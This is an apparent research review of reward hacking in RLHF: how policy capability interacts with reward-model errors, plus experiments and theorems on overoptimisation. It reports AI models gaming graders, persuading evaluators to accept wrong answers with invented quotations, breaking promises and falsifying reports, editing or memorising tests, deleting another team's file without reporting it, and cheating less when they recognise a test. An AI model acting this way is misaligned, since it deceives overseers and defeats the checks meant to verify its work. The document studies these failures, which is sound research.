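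An ordinary language model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so in practice a weak and a strong policy differ in how often they produce the exploit before optimisation. In the earlier flawed-output example, the flaw's probability rose from 0.1% to 95.7% at β = 0.5. If a weaker policy produces the same flaw once in a million outputs, its probability rises only to 2.2% at the same β. Training might not reach even 2.2%, because a run that draws 10,000 outputs for the prompt has only a 1% chance of including the flaw.

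A modest difference in skill can make one policy a thousand times more likely than another to write a flawed output that fools the reward model. Suppose a ten-step argument for a wrong conclusion fools the reward model only if every step looks right. A policy that makes each step look right half the time, independently of the others, writes such an argument about once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that does so a quarter of the time writes one about once in a million.

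### Claims that the reward model cannot check

The Llama 2 researchers wanted their reward models to share the chat models' knowledge because a mismatch could lead to "favoring hallucinations", meaning confident false statements. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this could happen even if labelers check facts carefully. Suppose their preferences correspond to scores of 2 for a true specific claim, 0 for a vague answer and −2 for a false specific claim. Suppose also that the reward model can't tell true claims from false ones, so it has to give both the same score. If 90% of the specific claims in the training data are true, labelers prefer a specific claim to a vague answer about 80% of the time, and the reward model learns to score every specific claim about 1.4 points above a vague answer.

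This score is reasonable on the training data. But a policy that can't produce the correct date or dosage gains 1.4 points by inventing one, whereas a well-informed scorer would deduct 2. The policy also gets no extra reward for giving the right answer. The reward model may also have learned false information and mark down correct answers that contradict it. In that case, training pushes a better-informed policy towards the reward model's mistakes.

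Differences in knowledge probably don't explain every mismatch between a policy and a reward model. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, the mismatched reward models were trained from the same pretrained model as the policy, so they must have learned much the same facts.

### Persuasive answers that are no more correct

A policy can also exploit weaknesses that a reward model learned from people, such as a tendency to believe fluent arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

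In Wen and colleagues' first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. One imitated human judgments of such arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing each program's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

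They then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could refer to the story. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
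| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When evaluators judged the model trained with the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance. Before this training, the model often contradicted itself, for instance by starting to defend one option and ending with the other. The trained model argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

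In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the study's code. Neither reward model for the story questions was given the story, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The training code also cut the policy's copy of each story from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time.

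They then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full story, while the newer model or the reasoning step seems to have stopped the decline.

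Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody has shown that people would be harder to fool after the corrections. The programming task had similar but milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges often can't read everything.

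The story experiments are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they are more useful as an example of an extreme information gap. The reward model could judge only how an argument sounded, training made the arguments sound better, and the improvement carried over to people who had the story in front of them. The experiments did not vary the policy's size, so the claim that a more capable policy would learn to persuade even better is an inference.

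### Working out what the grader rewards

In the mechanisms described so far, the policy finds errors by chance and training reinforces them. A policy that can work out what its scorer rewards might instead look for errors directly. Wang and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, exploitation escalates from surface features such as length to fabricated reasoning, then to the biases of a particular judge, and finally to tampering with tests or logs.

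Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model pay more attention to its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and the developers or users preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, each copy's code should shift towards the style that its documents say the grader prefers.

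They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

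Another test set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its work. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

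The late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Attention to the grader therefore makes behaviour depend more on whether the grader is right. This is not harmful in itself, but it is a problem if the grader is a weak reward model with many errors.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Both models had learned to edit the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training increased the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

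The o3 results come from a single training run and compare more training with less, so they don't test the effect of a larger capacity gap. The researchers also used the documents to tell the models what the grader rewarded, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can discover a real reward model's errors for itself. It does show that a model may act on such knowledge, and that reinforcement learning can make this more likely.

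### Earning the reward honestly

Penalised training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so two outputs with the same score keep the same relative odds however strong the optimisation. If a good output and a flawed one score equally well, the trained policy is still more likely to produce whichever one the base policy produced more often.

To see this, add a good output to the flawed-output example, with a true reward and a proxy reward of 5. The flawed output still has a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 5, and everything else scores 0. At β = 0.5:

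| Base policy | Good outputs before | Flawed outputs before | Good outputs after | Flawed outputs after | Mean true reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.1% | 0.1% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.96 |
| More capable, mainly at the task | 10% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 4.94 |
| More capable, mainly at the flaw | 0.2% | 2% | 9.1% | 90.7% | −0.45 |

Both of the more capable policies produce good outputs more often than the weaker one before training, but one of them ends up much worse after training. The result depends on whether greater capability makes good outputs more frequent faster than it does flawed outputs with equally high scores.

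Skill at the task protects a policy less if the reward model scores the flawed output higher than the good one. If the flawed output in the second row scored 7 instead of 5, its share after training would be 35% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25. A reward with a ceiling, such as a rubric score, limits this problem, because a flawed output can't score higher than a good one that already has full marks.

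A more capable policy may also need to change less during training. Training a policy to give only good outputs takes 6.9 nats of KL divergence if the base policy gives them 0.1% of the time, but only 2.3 nats if it gives them 10% of the time. The coverage factor, which limits how much the reward model's average error can grow, falls from 31.6 to 3.2, so for the same initial error, the upper limit on the final error is a tenth as large. But the initial error may be higher if the reward model was trained on a weaker policy's outputs.

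The corrected story experiment fits this account. Once the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training on the proxy reward improved accuracy.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from programming, although its proxy is a set of tests and not a reward model. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code to pass them. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as real use would. For example, the visible tests for a database covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The researchers measured exploitation as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

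Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap. Part of this trend may reflect competence rather than restraint, because a weak model can honestly build each feature and then fail to make them work together, which counts towards the gap just as deliberate cheating does. The most blatant case was a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that had memorised the test inputs.

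More capable models don't always cheat less. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests.

Task difficulty also matters. In SpecBench, the gap among the worst 10% of runs grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A model that can solve a short task honestly may be unable to do so on a long one. If developers give better models harder tasks, honest success may not become any easier relative to exploitation.

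## Does a larger policy exploit a fixed reward model more in experiments?

Larger policies have done more harm than smaller ones in some experiments, about the same in others, and less in a few. The clearest cases of greater harm come from small neural networks that learned a task from scratch under reward formulas written by hand. In experiments with language models, a larger policy usually gained less from training against a fixed scorer, but it didn't exploit the scorer's errors much more, and its final outputs were often better. In one of these experiments, replacing a weak scorer with a strong one had a far larger effect than quadrupling the policy's size.

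### Hand-written rewards and networks of different sizes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine flawed proxies across the four tasks. Some proxies gave part of the goal the wrong weight, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and one measured the right quantity on only part of the road. For each task they trained networks of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and scored the agents with the true reward.

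In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. For example, if 20 highway cars travel at 18 metres per second while one car merges at 15, the average is 17.9. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 20, the average rises to 19.0, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

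| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | – |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
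| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it. Most of the proxies were also positively correlated with the true reward, so they looked reasonable by an ordinary check. Only the speed proxy at the merge was negatively correlated.

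How bad these outcomes were depends on what you accept as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse because the true reward also counted the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. In the insulin simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's total bill. A doctor might well prefer the larger networks' treatment. The car stuck on the ramp is much more clearly a failure.

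Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than size. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, but longer training did harm after an initial period in which both rewards rose. So even with the same kind of flaw, whether greater capability does harm can depend on how capability is measured.

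Capability sometimes helped. When the researchers rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving without shooting, the larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, which was the true reward. (Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.)

These experiments are strong evidence that a more capable agent can find a bad strategy that a weaker one misses. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the proxies were formulas that software calculated without error, so the only fault was in the formulas themselves. The agents also started from random behaviour, with no pretrained base policy and no penalty for moving away from one, so a larger network did not start out any better at the real task.

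### Larger language models and a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran a small test of policy size in their gold-model study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, and then against one of 3 billion. The policy therefore ranged from 0.4 to 500 times the size of its reward model.

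The larger policy did not overoptimise faster, as the researchers had expected it to. Its gold score started higher and rose less before peaking, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence as for the smaller policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This held with both reward models. The larger policy also moved less far from its base policy in a given number of reinforcement learning steps. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, based on the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised optimisation. If training amounts to updating a prior, a larger policy only brings a better model of how people write answers, and doesn't optimise any harder against the reward model.

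Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, was also no larger than the larger policy. If that policy had learned to make mistakes too subtle for a judge of its own size, the gold model would probably have missed them, making the gap look smaller than it was. Gao and colleagues' warning about policies that can manipulate a reward model also applies here.

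In 2024, Hou and colleagues trained policies of a much wider range of sizes, from 9 to 200 billion parameters, against a larger fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters. The average improvement on three tests of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

The largest policy was about six times the size of its reward model, but this gap can't fully explain why larger policies gained less from training. The gains also shrank as policies grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, and no policy in the experiment was larger than that. A larger policy already answers more questions correctly before training, so it has less left to learn from any scorer. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate rewards may be holding back training in general, but they didn't measure how far the reward model overrated each policy's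 outputs. Every average gain they report is positive, so the experiment doesn't show training making larger policies worse on average.

They also kept the policy at 9 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. The larger reward model helped a little. With four sampled answers per prompt, PPO raised the policy's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion one. With 16 answers per prompt, the results were closer, at 53.0 and 53.6.

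Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO come close to testing what happens when the reward model grows along with the policy. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, so the policy and its reward model are the same network and always the same size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* applied these methods to models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. The decline in quality described earlier still occurred, so overoptimisation doesn't require a capacity gap. The larger models were generally less affected, but because the policy and reward model improved together, this doesn't show whether a large policy would be safe with a small reward model.

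### Weak and strong rubric verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues varied both the scorer and the policy, and counted the scorer's mistakes directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak rubric verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) as the scorer. On medical criteria, the weak verifier agreed with the panel of three frontier models 82.9% of the time, somewhat more often than on the science criteria described earlier.

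Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. A new credit counted as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that were wrong, weighted by each criterion's importance:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all new credits)

Because a single panel member's approval is enough to clear a credit, the rate probably understates the problem. It rose steeply under the weak verifier:

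| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of what the weak verifier counted as progress. The strong verifier still made mistakes, but the policy didn't get steadily better at finding them. In total, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one.

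The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't making more exploitative gains. Suppose a policy gains credit for 100 criteria early in training and 60 later, with 40 credited wrongly each time. The rate rises from 40% to 67% only because correct credits fell from 60 to 20. HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, measures the policy's quality without the training verifier. With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. So the policy trained with the weak verifier did get worse, though it remained better than the base policy on this measure.

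The researchers then repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% at all three sizes and rose by about 25 points. The weak verifier gave all three policies similar final scores, but the panel gave the larger ones more reward. A larger policy's answers were therefore better for the same proxy score, and the gap between its proxy and panel scores was smaller. However, the share of its new credits that were wrong was no smaller.

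This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a larger policy always exploits a weak scorer more, but it covers a fairly narrow range. The largest policy was less than five times the size of the smallest, all three came from the same model family, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

### How rubric verifiers fail

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs by the kind of mistake the verifier had made. Three kinds were about equally common:

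- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** For example, a criterion requires an answer to name a drug's side effect and say when to see a doctor, and the verifier accepts an answer that only names the side effect.
- **Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%).** An answer recommends a blood test, and the verifier assumes it has also explained why.
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** A criterion asks for a specific claim about kidney function, and the verifier accepts a general remark about kidneys.

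The proportions of each kind of error hardly changed during training or between subjects. They were also nearly the same for the weak and strong verifiers, even though the weak one made many more errors. The policy seems to have found more errors of the same kinds rather than new kinds. These are ordinary reading errors, and a policy can benefit from them without understanding its verifier, by giving vague answers that touch on every topic in a rubric.

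### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues test for rubric defects by comparing verdicts with and without the rubric. They also applied this test to the medical run with the strong verifier. The three frontier models favoured the trained policy over the base policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favoured the base policy on 78.4% when they did not.

Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the completeness rating by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and the overall rating by 1.02. It also made the answers 2.8 times as long.

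The rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing facts that a good answer might mention is much easier than listing every false statement that a bad one might make. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

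The rubric-free prompt included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and mark down padding, so another prompt might have led to milder judgments. Nobody retrained the policy on rebalanced rubrics, so the link between the rubrics' weights and the decline is only a correlation. Still, the disagreement is too large to dismiss. It also makes the strong verifier's good HealthBench result harder to interpret, because HealthBench uses rubrics too, and about three-quarters of their weight is on things a response should include.

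Even here, the stronger verifier reduced the fall in overall quality, though it did not prevent it. The fall with the weak verifier was more than twice as large as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as large in science.

### Models that read images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of sizes. They trained Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer a question accompanied by an image, or to refuse if the request was dangerous. The outcome-only reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. Neither was a learned reward model. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged whether each trained model's output showed reward hacking and whether it was better or worse than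 the output from before reinforcement learning.

| Policy size | Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | Outputs worse than before, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

The larger policies hacked less often under both rewards. This is the opposite of what happened with the traffic agents, although both experiments used written rules. Still, after training on the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs were worse than before, and average quality fell at every size. The answer-aware reward improved average quality at every size, but the gains followed no clear trend: 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, from smallest to largest model.

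Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1. The effect of size varied among the three training algorithms they compared, all of which score each output relative to others for the same prompt. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. With GRPO, it stayed between 48% and 53%. With RLOO, it stayed at 67–68%, but the share of harmless requests that the policy handled worse than before rose with size, from 79.5% to 86.1%. Researchers who tested only one algorithm could therefore have concluded that size helps, hurts or makes little difference.

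The study covers one model family, and its judge belongs to that family. If the judge was more lenient towards fluent outputs that resembled its own, it may have undercounted hacking by the larger models.

### Capability in coding agents

*SpecBench* found that more capable models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. Zhao and colleagues measured capability by general knowledge rather than size, and they didn't train any of the models. They let an agent revise its program repeatedly and kept versions that passed more visible tests, so the optimisation is closer to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning.

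The supposed C compiler that had memorised its test inputs passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because its visible score was higher. A more honest agent would have helped, and so would a selection rule that did not depend entirely on the visible tests.

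Such blatant exploits were rare, and failures to combine features were more common. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

The researchers also added visible tests that combined features. This cut the gap from 35 to 9 points for the database task, but raised it by 25 points for the compiler and changed it little on several other tasks. Better tests helped when the agent could solve the problem but had lacked a reason to, not when the task was too hard for it. This supports the earlier argument that a more capable policy may exploit less because it can earn the reward honestly.

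### How often do the newest models cheat?

The strongest models of late 2026 appear only in evaluations of finished systems. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

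OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Rates varied widely even within one company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Gray Swan reported a rate of 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures are evidence against any simple rule that more capable models cheat more. They can't show that capability reduces cheating, because developers also train their models not to cheat, and each company does it differently. They measure habits that remain after training, not what happens when a model trains against a weak reward model.

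In a less reassuring test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked.

A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, evaluations that a model can easily recognise will understate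 how often the most capable models cheat.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments that varied size within a model family or type of network differ in what scored the policy, how the researchers compared policies and what they measured:

| Experiment | Scorer | Basis of comparison | Result for larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Written formulas | After training from scratch | True reward fell for five of nine proxies |
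| Gao and colleagues | Learned reward models | Equal KL divergence | Smaller gain, nearly equal gap between proxy and gold scores |
| Hou and colleagues | Learned reward models | Same training method | Smaller gain on benchmarks |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Language model with a rubric | Similar training, one verifier | Better answers, equal growth in the exploitation rate |
| Yao and colleagues | Written rules and keyword checks | Same reward and algorithm | Fewer hacked outputs, except with some algorithms |

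The type of scorer explains some of the disagreement. If a written formula gives its highest score to a bad strategy, a better optimiser will tend to find that strategy. Under the speed formula, for example, stopping the merging car earned a higher score. A learned reward model's errors are less regular, and a policy may never encounter the worst of them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues also used written rules and mostly found less hacking in larger models.

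The policy's prior training probably matters more. Pan and colleagues trained all their agents from scratch, so the main advantage of a larger network was that it could represent more complicated strategies. A larger language model starts with more knowledge of the task from pretraining, so when it can do the task, the extra size may help it do the task as intended more than it helps it exploit the reward.

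Size is also an unreliable measure of capability, since a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 can outperform a much larger one from 2022. None of these experiments varied how much a policy could reason while keeping its size and reward model fixed. In the traffic simulation, finer control caused harm without any increase in the agents' size.

Even within one experiment, the answer can depend on whether policies are compared at equal KL divergence or after equal numbers of training steps. Gao and colleagues found almost equal overoptimisation at equal KL divergence. Their larger policy moved less in each step, so after the same number of steps it would have been less far along its overoptimisation curve. That advantage would disappear if a developer trained it for longer to compensate. Best-of-n avoids this problem because the standard formula gives the same divergence for the same n, whatever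 the policy's size.

Finally, a smaller gain isn't the same as greater harm. Take two policies with invented scores on a common scale:

| Policy | True quality before training | True quality after | Proxy score after | Gain in true quality | Proxy score minus true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Larger | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A larger policy can gain less than a smaller one (as in Hou and colleagues' experiment), have a proxy score that overstates its quality by the same amount as the smaller policy's (Gao and colleagues), and still produce better outputs (Mahmoud and colleagues). Much of the apparent conflict between the language-model studies therefore arises because they measured different things.

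The conflict with Pan and colleagues is more serious, because in their experiments the larger agent was worse in absolute terms. The language-model studies don't rule out a similar reversal in more capable models. Their largest policy, from 2024, had 200 billion parameters, and the studies that counted exploited outputs stopped at 32 billion. No policy in these size-controlled experiments comes close to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 in capability. A smooth trend across smaller models is weak evidence about models that strong, particularly since four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies seemed safe until the network passed a certain size.

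## Could any reward model withstand a policy of unlimited capability?

In principle, a reward model that was nearly right about every possible output would withstand any policy. No experiment can test a policy of unlimited capability, but several theorems describe what such a policy would do, and most of them suggest that a reward model this accurate is very hard to build. The theorems rely on strong assumptions, which fit some uses of reward models much better than others.

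### When is a proxy unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it puts any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward:

J(π₁) < J(π₂) and Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂)

Let J(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and Ĵ(π) its expected proxy reward. The proxy is unhackable if no policy has a higher Ĵ but a lower J than another, so increasing the expected proxy reward can't reduce the expected true reward.

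A proxy is unhackable if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable proxies exist if the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's probabilities. The theorem holds however the environment responds to actions, provided that there are finitely many situations and actions and that rewards depend only on the current situation and action.

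They give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot simply cleans a room or doesn't. But if the robot can also act at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning only the attic, and only half of the time, earns an average of 0.5 points on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns one true point and no proxy points.

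Language models also choose at random, so even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can be hackable. Take three outputs to one prompt:

| Output | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Good | 1 | 1 |

A policy that always gives the fair output has a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives the good output 55% of the time and the poor one otherwise has 0.55 on both. The first policy therefore has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. Limiting the KL divergence from the base policy doesn't remove the problem, because the policies within any fixed distance still contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward doesn't remove it either.

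Under a second theorem, a useful unhackable proxy does exist if the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. The theorem fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that tells them apart either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. Even the corrected theorem doesn't help developers much, because it guarantees that some suitable proxy exists, not that a learned reward model is one, and because reinforcement learning isn't confined to a short list of policies.

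Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and it is too strict for the three-output example, where the loss is always less than 0.1 and full optimisation leads to the good output. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves its true reward below the base policy's. By that definition, the three-output proxy is harmless. So was the weak rubric verifier in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, if HealthBench is the true reward.

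### A small error on every output

Developers care more about how much true reward they could lose than about whether any reversal exists. Suppose a reward model's score is within ε of the true reward on every possible output. Let ŷ be the output with the highest score and y* the best output. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − ε ≥ r̂(y*) − ε ≥ r(y*) − 2ε

A policy that maximises the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, however capable it is.

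Errors can build up over a long task. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) includes a standard result that a reward error of at most ε per step changes the best achievable value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100 times the error at a single step. The policy's behaviour can change abruptly even when its value barely does, because a tiny error can switch the policy between two actions that are almost tied. Such ties can arise when a reward counts only the final answer, which gives no reason to prefer sound reasoning to a justification invented afterwards.

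This guarantee requires the error to be small on every output, including outputs that nobody has labelled. Developers can estimate only the average error on outputs like those they have labelled, and the coverage bounds show how little that average limits the error on other outputs.

### Proxies that omit something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit part of what people want. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people are better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so raising some attributes eventually means lowering others. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the agent maximizes it.

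Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation could go like this:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
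|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
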